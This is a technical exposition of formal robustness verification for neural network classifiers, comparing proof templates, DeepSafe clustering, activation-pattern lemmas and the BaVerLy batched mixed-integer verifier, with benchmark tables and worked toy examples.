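The main experiments test whether a classifier gives the same answer when an attacker can alter one 2-by-2 patch anywhere on the image. The patch has 27 × 27 = 729 possible positions on an MNIST image and 31 × 31 = 961 on a CIFAR-10 image. Each position is a separate query, and the image counts as robust only if the verifier proves all of them. This setting suits templates because hundreds of queries share the same image and class.

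Fischer and colleagues trained networks with seven layers of 200 neurons to resist patches, and used the first 100 test images of each dataset. The table compares DeepZ alone with DeepZ plus one template per image, placed at different layers.

| Template layer | MNIST: queries matched | MNIST: seconds per image | CIFAR-10: queries matched | CIFAR-10: seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No template | | 2.10 | | 3.27 |
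| 1 | 18.6% | 1.94 | 0.1% | 2.98 |
| 2 | 85.6% | 1.15 | 27.1% | 2.53 |
| 3 | 94.1% | 1.22 | 33.7% | 2.32 |
| 4 | 95.2% | 1.41 | 34.4% | 2.47 |

On MNIST, the match rate rises steeply between layers 1 and 2 and then levels off, so waiting beyond layer 3 to look for a match adds almost no matches and reduces the saving. The layer 1 rate is not comparable with the much higher 61% measured earlier, because the networks differ and the earlier count included only images with a proved ball.

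On CIFAR-10 with the template at layer 1, only one query in a thousand matched, so the run should have taken slightly longer than DeepZ alone, but it was 9% faster. Something other than containment must account for the speedup, perhaps a difference in the code or in the measurement, and it may also have inflated the other CIFAR-10 savings.

Only about 34% of the CIFAR-10 queries matched, but the verifier could prove only 42.2% of all CIFAR-10 queries, with or without a match. Matches therefore made up about 80% of the provable queries, compared with 97% on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 network also classified only 48.8% of test images correctly. If queries about misclassified images count as failures, they would account for most of the unproved queries.

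For the remaining tests, Fischer and colleagues placed templates at both layers 2 and 3. This was the fastest choice on MNIST, at 1.09 seconds, but on CIFAR-10 it was slower than using layer 3 alone.

| Network | DeepZ alone (s) | With templates (s) | Speedup | Queries matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 layers of 200 | 2.10 | 1.10 | 1.9 | 94.1% |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 500 | 2.70 | 1.32 | 2.0 | 93.0% |
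| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 200 | 3.28 | 2.45 | 1.3 | 33.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers of 500 | 5.48 | 4.48 | 1.2 | 34.2% |

With 3-by-3 patches, the speedups were about 1.6x on MNIST and 1.3x on CIFAR-10. All four networks are fully connected, so every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. Fischer and colleagues expected convolutional networks, whose neurons take input from only a small neighbourhood, to be harder. Das and colleagues later found that the same fixed choice of one template at layers 2 and 3 slowed verification on some networks by up to 14%.

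### More templates, more matches, more time

Extra templates should cover queries that the first one misses. To make the templates differ, Fischer and colleagues divided the pixels into regions and built one template per region, from a set of images in which only that region's pixels can vary. They tried this on the smaller MNIST network.

| Templates | Queries matched | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
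| None | | 2.14 |
| 1, whole image | 94.1% | 1.11 |
| 2, centre and border | 94.6% | 1.41 |
| 4, one per quarter | 95.0% | 3.49 |

Using four templates took more time than using none. Four templates matched 0.9 percentage points more of the queries than one template did, or about seven of the 729. DeepZ alone takes roughly 3 milliseconds per patch query, so seven extra matches can save at most about 0.02 seconds, while the additional templates took 2.38 seconds.

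Part of the reason is probably that building a template takes far more computation than proving a patch query. The zonotope for a whole-image ball starts with 784 noise terms, one per pixel, while the one for a 2-by-2 patch starts with four. The search for ε also reruns the verifier through the whole network at each step.

### How close the savings came to the ideal

Fischer and colleagues also worked out, for the smaller MNIST network, what speedup a single template would give if every query matched it.

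| Template layer | Measured speedup | If every query matched | If every query matched and templates cost nothing to build or test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 3.75 | 4.57 |
| 2 | 1.83 | 2.51 | 2.90 |
| 3 | 1.72 | 1.92 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 1.49 | 1.56 | 1.69 |

At layer 4 the measured speedup is already 96% of what perfect matching would give, so a better template would hardly help there. Better templates could help more in the early layers. A template at layer 1 that matched every query would make verification nearly four times as fast, but the one built there matched fewer than one in five.

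About 3% of the queries have no proof to share, so perfect matching is not quite attainable. Even if a template matched every query and required no computation, the verifier would still have to do the work up to layer k separately for each query. At layer 2, that work alone limits the speedup to 2.9×.

### Rotation, contrast and brightness

A second set of experiments concerns small geometric changes, such as rotations. When an image rotates, its pixel values trace a curved path through the input space. The verifier must cover this path with a simple shape such as a box, and for a wide range of angles the box is too loose for a proof. Verifiers therefore cut the range into narrow pieces and verify each piece as a separate query. These pieces do not overlap, and most do not contain the original image.

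Fischer and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 2 degrees either way, a 10% change in contrast and a 1% change in brightness. They used 100 MNIST images, the network with seven layers of 200 neurons, and one template per image. Das and colleagues count 64, 216, 512 or 1,000 queries per image when each of the three ranges is cut into 4, 6, 8 or 10 parts.

| Queries per image | Images proved robust | Queries matched | DeepZ alone (s) | With a template (s) | Speedup |
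|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 73% | 73.1% | 3.06 | 1.87 | 1.6 |
| 216 | 91% | 91.0% | 9.29 | 3.81 | 2.4 |
| 512 | 93% | 94.2% | 20.64 | 7.48 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 94.9% | 38.50 | 13.38 | 2.9 |

With finer cuts, more images can be proved robust, and the template also becomes more useful. Each query covers a smaller region, so more queries fit inside the template, and the work of building it is spread over more of them. The saving is large enough that a designer can use finer cuts without increasing the total time. Running 1,000 queries with a template took less time than running 512 without one, and proved two more images robust.

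Rotations of up to 40 degrees either way, a much wider range split into 200 pieces, were harder to verify. The verifier could prove 82.1% of the pieces, but it could prove all 200 for only 15% of the images. For this test, Fischer and colleagues built each template from a ball around a rotated copy of the image, with the copies spaced evenly over the range.

| | No template | One template | Two templates | Three templates |
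|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries matched | | 38.0% | 41.1% | 58.5% |
| Seconds per image | 11.79 | 9.15 | 9.21 | 8.34 |

This time three templates were faster than one. A single template had matched fewer than half of the provable queries, so the others had more left to match. Each match also saved more time, since DeepZ alone took about 59 milliseconds on a rotation query, about twenty times as long as on a patch query.

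## Clustering a training set to speed up proofs for new inputs

In the experiments so far, each template came from the same image as the queries it had to match. This helps when each image has hundreds of queries, but not when a designer needs one proof for each of 10,000 images, because building a template takes several runs of the verifier and a single proof takes only one. The templates would have to be built in advance from other images.

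Researchers had already tried two other ways to prove facts about whole groups of inputs, first clustering the inputs themselves and later looking for on/off states that many inputs share.

### Regions around clusters of inputs

Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *DeepSafe*, looked for regions of the input space in which a network gives every input the same label. They clustered all the inputs with known labels using k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres. They began with as many clusters as labels, then ran k-means again inside any cluster with mixed labels until every cluster had a single label.

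For each cluster, they defined a candidate region containing all inputs within distance r of the cluster's centre. They set r to the average distance of the members from the centre, not the largest, because inputs near the edge of a cluster are less certain to share its label. Then, for each wrong label, they used the complete verifier Reluplex to check whether any input in the region scores at least as high for that label as for the right one. If no such input exists for any wrong label, the network gives the cluster's label to every input in the region, including inputs that nobody has collected. If the check succeeds for only some wrong labels, it still rules out those mistakes within the region.

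The proof does not establish that the label is correct. Gopinath and colleagues instead assume that anything close to a dense cluster of 3s is also a 3. The region may also leave out many of the cluster's members, since some lie further than r from the centre.

Gopinath and colleagues first tested this on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones whose networks have five inputs, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft. About 2.7 million labelled inputs gave 7,100 clusters with more than one member. Reluplex proved 18 of the 40 densest regions safe for every label and found counterexamples in six. In most of the others, it reached the 12-hour limit. They clustered by straight-line distance, which Reluplex cannot handle, so they verified only the points whose coordinate differences from the centre add up to at most r. In five dimensions, these points fill about 5% of the sphere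 of radius r.

On MNIST, the method did not prove any region completely safe. The 60,000 training images formed 4,524 clusters of two or more images, with 3,029 images left on their own. Reluplex found counterexamples in all ten of the densest regions, and in eight of them it found one for every wrong label.

Even a safe region would rarely have been large enough to contain an ε-ball. Changing each of an image's 784 pixels by 0.1 adds up to a distance of 78.4, so a region must have at least that radius to hold a single ball at ε = 0.1. The pixel values of an average MNIST digit add up to only about 100. Gopinath and colleagues suggest that where dense clusters keep splitting, the inputs probably contain too much irrelevant detail and should be clustered at a higher layer of abstraction.

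### Activation patterns as lemmas

Two years later, in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) grouped inputs by whether neurons inside the network are on or off. Each of their rules fixes the on/off states of some neurons in one layer and leaves the other neurons unconstrained. They call a rule a layer property if every input that satisfies it has a particular output property, such as being classified as a 3.

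The inputs that satisfy such a rule can lie in many separate parts of the input space. Gopinath and colleagues also studied rules that fix every neuron feeding into the ones they constrain. The inputs that satisfy one of these stricter rules form a single convex region, but it often contains little more than the input the rule came from and a few near copies.

To find candidate rules, they ran the network on a large dataset, recorded which neurons in a layer were on, and trained a decision tree to predict the class from these records. A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no tests, here whether a single neuron is on. Each path through the tree that led to inputs of only one class became a candidate rule, which they then tried to prove with Reluplex. If Reluplex found a counterexample, they strengthened the rule by fixing more neurons.

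A proved rule σ can serve as a lemma. Suppose a query asks whether every input in a region A has the output property B. It is enough to prove two things:

- every input in A satisfies σ
- every input that satisfies σ has the property B

The second statement doesn't involve A, so one proof of it works for every query about B. The first statement involves only the layers up to the one that σ describes.

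Gopinath and colleagues tried this on an ACAS Xu network with six layers of 50 neurons. They found a rule in layer 5 for the advice "clear of conflict" that fitted about 109,000 of 384,221 recorded inputs. Reluplex could prove the rule only after they had fixed 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. Proving the rule in this form took five minutes, and proving that one query's region satisfied it took another two, whereas a direct proof of the query took 31 minutes.

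They selected the same rule for two more queries, but it fitted only 69% and 58% of the recorded inputs in those regions. They split these regions into many pieces and checked the pieces in parallel. This finished both queries, including one on which the direct proof had timed out after 12 hours, but the lemma alone had been enough for a complete proof only once.

An ε-ball satisfies a rule like this only if all 48 neurons are stable throughout the ball, each in the required state. A template allows unstable neurons as long as their bounds fit inside it.

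On/off states can also be too coarse to prove anything. In the toy network, no on/off rule implies that the margin m is positive. The input (0.2, 0.1) turns on the same four neurons as A, but its margin is −2.6. A rule about values can prove that m is positive: if s is at least 4, then m is at least 1, whatever the value of r. This rule covers both A and B.

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that now finds threshold rules of this kind. A threshold rule is in effect a box template with some of its sides missing. The tool first tries to prove a rule for a box around the training inputs that satisfy the rule. If that fails, it shrinks the region, as a last resort to a single input. A proof for a single input is certain to succeed but useless for other queries.

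Their results also show why a rule learned from data needs a proof before anyone relies on it. One on/off rule for the digit 2 fitted 917 training images without exception, but about 5% of the held-out images that satisfied it were either not 2s or 2s that the network had misclassified.

### Building templates from a training set

In an appendix to their paper on templates, Fischer and colleagues use training data in a way that resembles both of these methods. They cluster training inputs, as in DeepSafe, but by their abstract shapes at a middle layer. The result is a set of reusable lemmas, which bound the neurons' values instead of fixing their on/off states. For each class, the procedure is:

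1. Run DeepZ on the ε-ball of every training image, and keep the layer-k shapes of the balls that it proves.
2. Cluster these shapes into groups of about 50.
3. Enclose each group in the smallest box that contains all its shapes, and try to prove the property for that box with a complete verifier.
4. Take the two proved boxes whose centres are closest and try to prove a single box around both groups. If this succeeds, replace the two boxes with the new one. Continue until no pair can merge.
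5. Keep the templates that cover the most training shapes, up to a chosen number.

The clustering in step 2 needs a distance between shapes, and Fischer and colleagues chose one that directly measures whether two shapes can share a proof. They draw the smallest box around both shapes and run the same kind of exact mixed-integer check on it that MIPVerify uses. The check returns e, the largest amount by which any wrong class's score exceeds the right class's score anywhere in the box. The distance is exp(e), which is less than 1 exactly when e is negative, meaning that the property holds on the whole box.

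For the toy queries A and B, the joint box after layer 1 has a lowest margin of −2, so e = 2 and the distance is about 7.4. After layer 2 the lowest margin is 1, so e = −1 and the distance is about 0.37. The joint proof fails at layer 1 and succeeds at layer 2, and this distance reflects that difference, which the Hamming distance between activation patterns could not do.

Comparing the shapes requires an exact check for every pair. A class with 6,000 training images has about 18 million pairs, so Fischer and colleagues run the check only on shapes whose centres are close together and give all other pairs a fixed maximum distance. K-means works on points rather than a table of distances, so they convert the table into points before clustering.

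A box drawn around several images can also have a shape that scaling one image's box cannot produce, as the box that A and B share at layer 2 does.

### Cutting away counterexamples

When the proof for a group's box fails, the exact check returns the point z where the property fails by the most. Fischer and colleagues remove z with a half-space constraint, a single linear inequality that cuts off part of the box. They place the cut between z and the original shapes, perpendicular to the line from the centre of the box to z.

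For example, in the joint box of A and B after layer 1, h1 and h2 both run from 0.5 to 4.5, so the centre is (2.5, 2.5), and the worst point is (0.5, 0.5). A cut at right angles to the line between these points has the form h1 + h2 ≥ c. The sum h1 + h2 is 1 at the worst point and at least 4 throughout both original boxes, so any c between 1 and 4 removes the worst point and keeps both boxes. With c = 3.8, s is at least 3.8 and the margin is at least 0.8, so the joint box, which could not be a template before the cut, now works as one.

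With c = 2, the margin could still fall to −1, so the procedure would need another cut. Fischer and colleagues therefore place their cuts close to the original shapes. This takes fewer cuts but removes more of the box, including some values that new images might have needed. They allow up to 30 cuts per template.

Finally, they widen each template by 5% in every dimension and check it again, up to ten times or until the check fails. Ten rounds make a box about 1.6 times as wide. The extra width is meant to cover new images whose values fall slightly outside those of the training images. If the template has cuts, they stay in place, and the procedure may add up to ten more to make the wider box provable.

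### Results on the MNIST test set

Fischer and colleagues tested the method on an MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons, trained to be robust. They built up to 25 templates per class at each of layers 3 and 4, then verified one ε-ball around each test image. The first table gives the results for boxes without cuts or widening, at ε = 0.05.

| Templates per class and layer | Matched, layer 3 only | Matched, layer 4 only | Matched, both layers | Total time, both layers (s) |
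|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 292 |
| 1 | 7.5% | 19.5% | 20.7% | 275 |
| 3 | 14.4% | 38.0% | 39.3% | 259 |
| 25 | 28.4% | 57.6% | 59.2% | 243 |

Matching different images is harder than matching perturbations of one image. One template per class and layer matched 21% of the new images, while a single template per image matched about 94% of the patch queries on MNIST, although on a different network.

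More templates helped, but with diminishing returns. Going from three to 25 raised the match rate by only about half. A better verifier could not raise it much further, because the exact check rejects a box only if the box contains a point that violates the property or the check runs out of time. The shapes of one class are evidently spread out such that a box around too many of them also contains violating points.

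The second table compares the different kinds of template, with up to 25 per class at both layers.

| Templates | Matched, ε = 0.05 | Time (s) | Matched, ε = 0.1 | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 292.1 | | 291.8 |
| Boxes | 59.2% | 243.1 | 47.4% | 257.9 |
| Boxes, widened | 60.6% | 241.4 | 49.2% | 257.8 |
| Boxes with cuts | 64.3% | 246.4 | 52.9% | 263.0 |

The fastest run, with widened boxes at ε = 0.05, matched 60.6% of the images but saved only 51 seconds, or 17%, mainly because every image still had to go through at least three of the five layers.

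At ε = 0.1 the templates matched fewer images. Fischer and colleagues report that the network classified 93% of the test images correctly and provably at this ε, so about 44% of the test set had a proof but matched no template.

They say widening improves both match rates and speed throughout. The match rates in the second table rise by one or two percentage points. The speedup is much less convincing, since widening saves under two seconds for ε = 0.05 and practically nothing for ε = 0.1.

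Cuts raised the match rate by about five points, and together with widening they brought it to 65.2% at ε = 0.05, the highest in the experiment. But verification took slightly longer than with plain boxes, because the extra matches did not make up for the slower containment test. To test one cut, the verifier computes a weighted sum over the layer's 100 neurons for each of the zonotope's noise terms. An MNIST ball has at least 784 noise terms, so one cut takes about 78,000 multiplications and a template with 30 cuts takes more than two million. Carrying the zonotope through a whole layer takes about eight million, so testing four such templates in full can take more arithmetic than the layer itself.

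Although a complete verifier had proved the templates, Fischer and colleagues saw no ε-ball that the templates confirmed and DeepZ alone could not.

These times exclude building the templates, which Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen say takes several hours. This involves running DeepZ on each training image, then running exact checks for neighbouring pairs, groups, merges, cuts and widened boxes.

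### When new inputs differ from the training set

The method chooses templates that cover as many training inputs as possible and assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution. MNIST suits this assumption because its training and test images come from the same source. Fischer and colleagues did not try the method on digits from elsewhere or on CIFAR-10, where even queries about a single image matched much less often. The rate of 60.6% is therefore better read as a result under good conditions than as the rate a designer should expect.

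If the assumption fails, the designer loses time, but any match is still a proof. The unproved rule for the digit 2, by contrast, gave wrong answers on some new images.

With plain boxes, a miss also takes little time. Comparing a query with 25 boxes takes at most 5,000 comparisons per layer, while carrying the zonotope through that layer takes eight million multiplications. Misses can still add up, as in the slowdowns of up to 14% that Das and colleagues measured, although those times include building the templates.

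A template remains valid if the designer later chooses another ε, because its proof is about values at a middle layer, not the size of the ball. Retraining the network invalidates every template, because each proof depends on the exact weights. A designer comparing many versions of a network would therefore have to repeat the preparation for each one.

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen also object that the preparation doesn't take into account the inputs the designer will later want to verify. This matters most when the test set is already available, as it usually is, because the designer can then look for similar images within it instead of predicting which images will come.

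## Verifying a group of inputs in one exact problem

BaVerLy, the verifier that Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen built on top of MIPVerify, uses no templates and needs no training images. It looks for similar computations within the set of images that the designer wants to verify, and it gives each image a definite verdict. Its inputs are a network, a set of images, a class and a value of ε. It works as follows:

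1. Run every image through the network. Mark an image as non-robust, and drop it, if the network assigns it to another class.
2. Choose a split layer.
3. Pick a mini-batch, a small group of images with similar activation patterns.
4. Bound each ε-ball in the mini-batch separately, from the input to the split layer.
5. Build one mixed-integer linear program for all the remaining layers, and ask the solver for a counterexample in any of the balls.
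6. If there is none, mark every ball in the mini-batch as robust. If there is one, verify the ball it belongs to alone, then return to the others.

BaVerLy repeats steps 3 to 6 until every image has a verdict.

BaVerLy also uses the solver to compute the bounds in step 4. For each neuron, it finds the smallest and largest weighted sums that the constraints of the earlier layers allow. A layer of 100 neurons can require solving 200 of these optimisation problems per ball, although heuristics skip some of them. Each interval is about as narrow as it can be, but the intervals still form a box, which doesn't capture how the neurons vary together.

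### Two ways to join the balls

At the split layer, BaVerLy has one box per ball and needs a single description of the whole group. The simplest choice is the bounding box, the smallest box that contains all of these boxes. When the toy network is split after layer 1, the bounding box for queries A and B runs from 0.5 to 4.5 at both neurons, and the joint proof fails at the point (0.5, 0.5), as before. This point lies in neither A's box nor B's, so it cannot be used to tell which query to recheck.

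BaVerLy instead requires the values at the split layer to lie in A's box or B's box. The margin is positive throughout both boxes, so the joint proof succeeds without the cuts that Fischer and colleagues needed to make the bounding box provable.

A bounding box becomes much more wasteful as the number of neurons grows. The boxes of A and B each have an area of 1, and their bounding box has an area of 16, so seven-eighths of it lies outside both. If the two boxes had 100 neurons and differed by the same amount at each, they would fill less than one part in 10⁵⁹ of their bounding box.

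### Writing "or" with linear constraints

A solution to a mixed-integer linear program must satisfy every constraint, so the program cannot directly express "or". Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen use the big-M method, in which a binary variable can turn off a constraint by adding a constant large enough that the constraint always holds.

Each ball j in the mini-batch gets one binary variable, Iⱼ. Let z be the output of a neuron at the split layer, lⱼ and uⱼ its bounds for ball j, and M the largest of the upper bounds. The constraints are:

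- I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₖ = 1
- z ≥ lⱼ·Iⱼ for every ball j
- z ≤ uⱼ·Iⱼ + M·(1 − Iⱼ) for every ball j

For A and B, M is 4.5 at both neurons, and the constraints work out like this:

| Constraint | When I_A = 1 and I_B = 0 | When I_A = 0 and I_B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| h1 ≥ 3.5·I_A | h1 ≥ 3.5 | h1 ≥ 0 |
| h1 ≤ 4.5·I_A + 4.5·(1 − I_A) | h1 ≤ 4.5 | h1 ≤ 4.5 |
| h1 ≥ 0.5·I_B | h1 ≥ 0 | h1 ≥ 0.5 |
| h1 ≤ 1.5·I_B + 4.5·(1 − I_B) | h1 ≤ 4.5 | h1 ≤ 1.5 |
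| h2 ≥ 0.5·I_A | h2 ≥ 0.5 | h2 ≥ 0 |
| h2 ≤ 1.5·I_A + 4.5·(1 − I_A) | h2 ≤ 1.5 | h2 ≤ 4.5 |
| h2 ≥ 3.5·I_B | h2 ≥ 0 | h2 ≥ 3.5 |
| h2 ≤ 4.5·I_B + 4.5·(1 − I_B) | h2 ≤ 4.5 | h2 ≤ 4.5 |

The middle column leaves exactly A's box, and the right-hand column leaves exactly B's.

The general proof has two directions. First, suppose a point satisfies the constraints. The binary variables add up to 1, so exactly one of them, say Iᵢ, equals 1. Ball i's constraints then put every neuron between its bounds for ball i, so the point lies in ball i's box.

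Second, if a point lies in ball i's box, setting Iᵢ to 1 and the other variables to 0 satisfies all the constraints. Ball i's constraints hold because the point is in its box. The constraints of every other ball reduce to z ≥ 0 and z ≤ M, which hold because ball i's lower bounds are never negative and its upper bounds never exceed M.

The second direction works because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. If BaVerLy applied the same constraints to the weighted sums before the ReLU, the condition z ≥ 0 could exclude negative values that a ball produces, and the solver might miss a counterexample.

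All the neurons in the layer must also share the same binary variables. If h1 and h2 each had their own, the solver could take h1 from B's box and h2 from A's, which would allow the point (0.5, 0.5) again.

### A tighter way to write the same union

The solver starts by letting the binary variables take fractional values, and this looser problem allows points outside both boxes. With I_A = I_B = 0.5, for example, h1 and h2 can both equal 1.75. Then s is 3.5, although it is at least 4 in both boxes. Because m is still at least 0.5 in the looser problem, the extra points do no harm here. On a harder group, they could force the solver to search through more cases.

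This is a known weakness of the big-M method. *Mixed Integer Linear Programming Formulation Techniques*, a survey by Vielma (2012), also covers a more compact encoding for sets whose constraints differ only in their constants, as those of boxes do. At each neuron it needs just two constraints:

l₁·I₁ + … + lₖ·Iₖ ≤ z ≤ u₁·I₁ + … + uₖ·Iₖ

When one variable equals 1 and the rest equal 0, this gives exactly the interval of that variable's ball. For A and B, the lower bounds become h1 ≥ 3.5·I_A + 0.5·I_B and h2 ≥ 0.5·I_A + 3.5·I_B. Adding them gives h1 + h2 ≥ 4·(I_A + I_B) = 4, even when the variables are fractional, so the slack in s disappears.

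In general, fractional variables give weighted averages of the boxes, which together fill the smallest convex set containing all of them, so no linear relaxation of the union can be tighter. The encoding is also smaller than BaVerLy's, with 200 of these constraints instead of 1,600 for eight balls at a layer of 100 neurons.

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen do not report trying this encoding. It might make BaVerLy faster, but Vielma warns that modern solvers are too complex for anyone to predict reliably which formulation will perform better.

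### From the split layer to the output

After the split layer, the joint problem uses the same constraints that MIPVerify uses for a single ball. The solver again finds a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, but these bounds must hold for every ball in the group. BaVerLy therefore computes them once per group rather than once per ball.

Shared bounds are wider, so they can make more neurons unstable. Das and colleagues point out that a neuron that is unstable for any query in a template must also be unstable for the template. The same holds for BaVerLy's joint bounds. Grouping can also make a neuron unstable when it is stable for each input alone, as happens at r for A and B.

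An unstable neuron makes a template's proof less precise, so the proof may fail. In BaVerLy, it instead adds a binary variable, which keeps the joint problem exact but may make it slower to solve.

The last constraint requires some other class to score at least as high as the correct one. MIPVerify can search for the adversarial example closest to the original image, but BaVerLy only has to determine whether one exists, so its solver stops at the first solution. In their comparisons, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen gave MIPVerify the same solver settings, so stopping early does not explain BaVerLy's advantage.

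### What happens after a counterexample

A solution to the joint problem contains a set of values at the split layer and one binary variable equal to 1, which identifies the suspect ball. The network may make an error in that ball, or the solution may be a false alarm, because a ball's box at the split layer can contain values that no input in the ball produces.

For example, the earlier query around (3, 1) with ε = 1 is robust, but its box after layer 2 includes the point s = 2, r = 0, where m is negative. If BaVerLy split the toy network after layer 2, it would flag this robust ball as possibly non-robust.

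To settle the matter, BaVerLy carries out a refinement:

1. It runs MIPVerify on the suspect ball through the whole network, reusing the bounds it already has up to the split layer.
2. It records MIPVerify's verdict.
3. It adds the constraint Iⱼ = 0 to the joint problem, which removes the suspect ball j, and the solver continues from where it stopped.
4. If the solver finds another counterexample, BaVerLy repeats the procedure. If not, all the remaining balls are robust.

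Suppose a third query, C, covers the ball of radius 0.5 around (1.5, 1.75), and BaVerLy groups it with A and B, splitting after layer 1. The network classifies the centre of C correctly, with a margin of 0.25, but the ball also contains (1, 1.25), where s is 2.25, r is 0 and m is −0.75. The solver finds a counterexample with I_C = 1, and MIPVerify confirms that C is not robust. With I_C set to 0, the solver finds no other counterexample, so A and B are robust.

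Moving the suspect to a smaller group would not help. The counterexample lies in the suspect's own box, so it would turn up again in any group that included the ball and used the same split layer.

The joint bounds on the later layers stay valid after a ball leaves, because they already covered every ball that remains. They may be wider than necessary, since they also cover the one that left, but BaVerLy saves time by not recomputing them.

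### Why every verdict is correct

If BaVerLy marks a ball as robust after a joint proof, the network misclassifies no input in that ball. Suppose it did misclassify some input x′ there. The values x′ produces at the split layer would lie in the ball's box. Setting the ball's binary variable to 1 and giving every later neuron the value the network computes for x′ would then satisfy all the constraints, including the one that requires an error. The solver would have found a solution, which contradicts the joint proof.

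All other verdicts on correctly classified images come from a complete check of a single ball. BaVerLy never marks such an image as non-robust based on the joint problem alone, so a false alarm takes extra time but cannot cause a wrong verdict.

The procedure also always ends, because each refinement removes one ball and a group of k balls needs at most k refinements. Given enough time, BaVerLy decides every ball, so it is a complete verifier.

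Like MIPVerify's guarantee, this one does not cover rounding errors.

### Ten images, step by step

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen illustrate the algorithm on ten MNIST images, x1 to x10, with ε = 0.1. A network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons classifies all ten images as the digit 0.

BaVerLy first chooses whether to split after layer 1 or layer 2. It picks x5 at random and verifies the ball around it with a split after layer 1, then does the same for x3 with a split after layer 2. Both balls are robust, so eight images remain. The second check takes less time, so BaVerLy chooses layer 2.

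BaVerLy then searches its clustering tree for a group of up to six images and gets five: x2, x4, x6, x7 and x10. It bounds each of the five balls separately up to layer 2 and builds one joint problem for the rest of the network. The solver finds a counterexample in the box of x2. MIPVerify then checks x2 alone and finds a real adversarial example, so x2 is not robust. BaVerLy sets the binary variable for x2 to 0 and runs the solver again. The solver finds no counterexample, which proves the other four balls robust.

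The last three images, x1, x8 and x9, form the second group. The solver finds no counterexample, so all three are robust.

BaVerLy has now found nine balls robust and one non-robust. Two joint problems settled seven of the ten images, and the other three needed individual checks. BaVerLy also records how quickly it verifies each group, to help it choose the sizes of later groups.

### Where to split the network

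BaVerLy analyses each ball separately up to the split and jointly after it, so an early split lets the balls share more of the work. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen argue that a late split is more precise, because the joint bounds loosen with each layer after the split. They report that an early split works well on some fully connected networks but causes false alarms, and so more refinements, on others.

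But splitting later does not always reduce false alarms. The toy query around (3, 1) raises a false alarm if BaVerLy splits after layer 2, but not if it splits after layer 1. In the box at layer 1, h1 is between 2 and 4 and h2 is between 0 and 2. The exact constraints for layer 2 preserve how s and r vary together, so m = 2·h1 − 3, which is at least 1.

For convolutional networks, BaVerLy always splits after the last convolutional layer. Each convolutional neuron takes input from only part of the previous layer, so the separate bounds are relatively quick to compute. The layer's output also tends to distinguish the classes well.

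For fully connected networks, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen found no single layer that worked best, so BaVerLy chooses the layer with a short trial. For each candidate layer, it picks a random image, verifies that image's ball alone with the split at that layer, and records how long this takes, including any refinement. It then uses the layer with the shortest time. The trial's verdicts count towards the final result.

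The trial is a rough guide. Each layer gets a different image, so one difficult image can make a good layer look slow. Each trial also covers a single ball, so it cannot measure how much time a group would save by sharing the later layers.

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen compared the split layer BaVerLy chooses with fixed split layers on two MNIST networks, one with five layers of 100 neurons and one with six. Each run covered 50 images of one digit at ε = 0.03. The table gives the hours taken, with the layer BaVerLy chose in brackets.

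| Network and digit | BaVerLy's choice | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, digit 0 | 2.98 (1) | 2.75 | 2.94 | 3.60 | 4.62 | |
| 5 layers, digit 1 | 2.92 (1) | 2.71 | 4.34 | 5.36 | 7.03 | |
| 5 layers, digit 2 | 2.93 (1) | 2.89 | 3.33 | 3.35 | 3.63 | |
| 6 layers, digit 0 | 2.83 (1) | 2.75 | 2.72 | 3.17 | 3.59 | 4.35 |
| 6 layers, digit 1 | 6.28 (3) | 7.99 | 7.16 | 6.23 | 8.56 | 10.69 |
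| 6 layers, digit 2 | 5.08 (1) | 5.02 | 4.76 | 4.41 | 4.59 | 5.38 |

Splitting at the last candidate layer took 1.2 to 2.6 times as long as splitting at the best one. The best layer also varied by digit within the same network. In the six-layer network, it was layer 2 for the digit 0 and layer 3 for the digits 1 and 2.

BaVerLy picked the fastest layer in four of the six runs, and in those runs the trial added between 2 and 14 minutes. Its worst result was for the digit 2 on the six-layer network, where it took 40 minutes longer than the best fixed layer.

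Always splitting after layer 1 was nearly as fast as BaVerLy, taking 24.1 hours over the six runs compared with 23.0. BaVerLy's trial saved 1.7 hours for the digit 1 on the six-layer network, but the fixed split was slightly faster in the other five runs. The trial's benefit remains uncertain because there were only six runs, each with randomly chosen trial images.

### Splitting and grouping are separate sources of speed

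BaVerLy changes two things at once: it cuts each verification problem in two at the split layer, and it groups the second halves. A worst-case comparison by Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen helps to separate the two effects. Let P be the number of ReLU neurons up to the split layer, Q the number after it, d the number of classes and k the number of balls in the group. If r balls need refinement, the worst-case times grow in proportion to:

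- one ball at a time: k·2^(P+Q+d)
- BaVerLy: k·2^P + 2^(k+Q+d) + r·2^(P+Q+d)

When no ball needs refinement, BaVerLy's last term disappears, and no remaining exponent contains both P and Q. This is a large improvement for a deep network. But a single refinement restores the full exponent, so the worst case improves only if no ball needs refinement.

The improvement comes entirely from the split, and grouping the balls makes the bound worse. If BaVerLy split each ball's problem in the same way but never grouped the balls, the second halves would take time proportional to k·2^(Q+d). For eight balls, that is 8 times 2^(Q+d), compared with a bound of 256 times 2^(Q+d) for the joint problem.

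Solvers rarely come close to the worst case, though. Tjeng and colleagues found that MIPVerify can spend nearly all of its time computing bounds. Grouping reduces this work because the solver computes the later layers' bounds once for the whole group.

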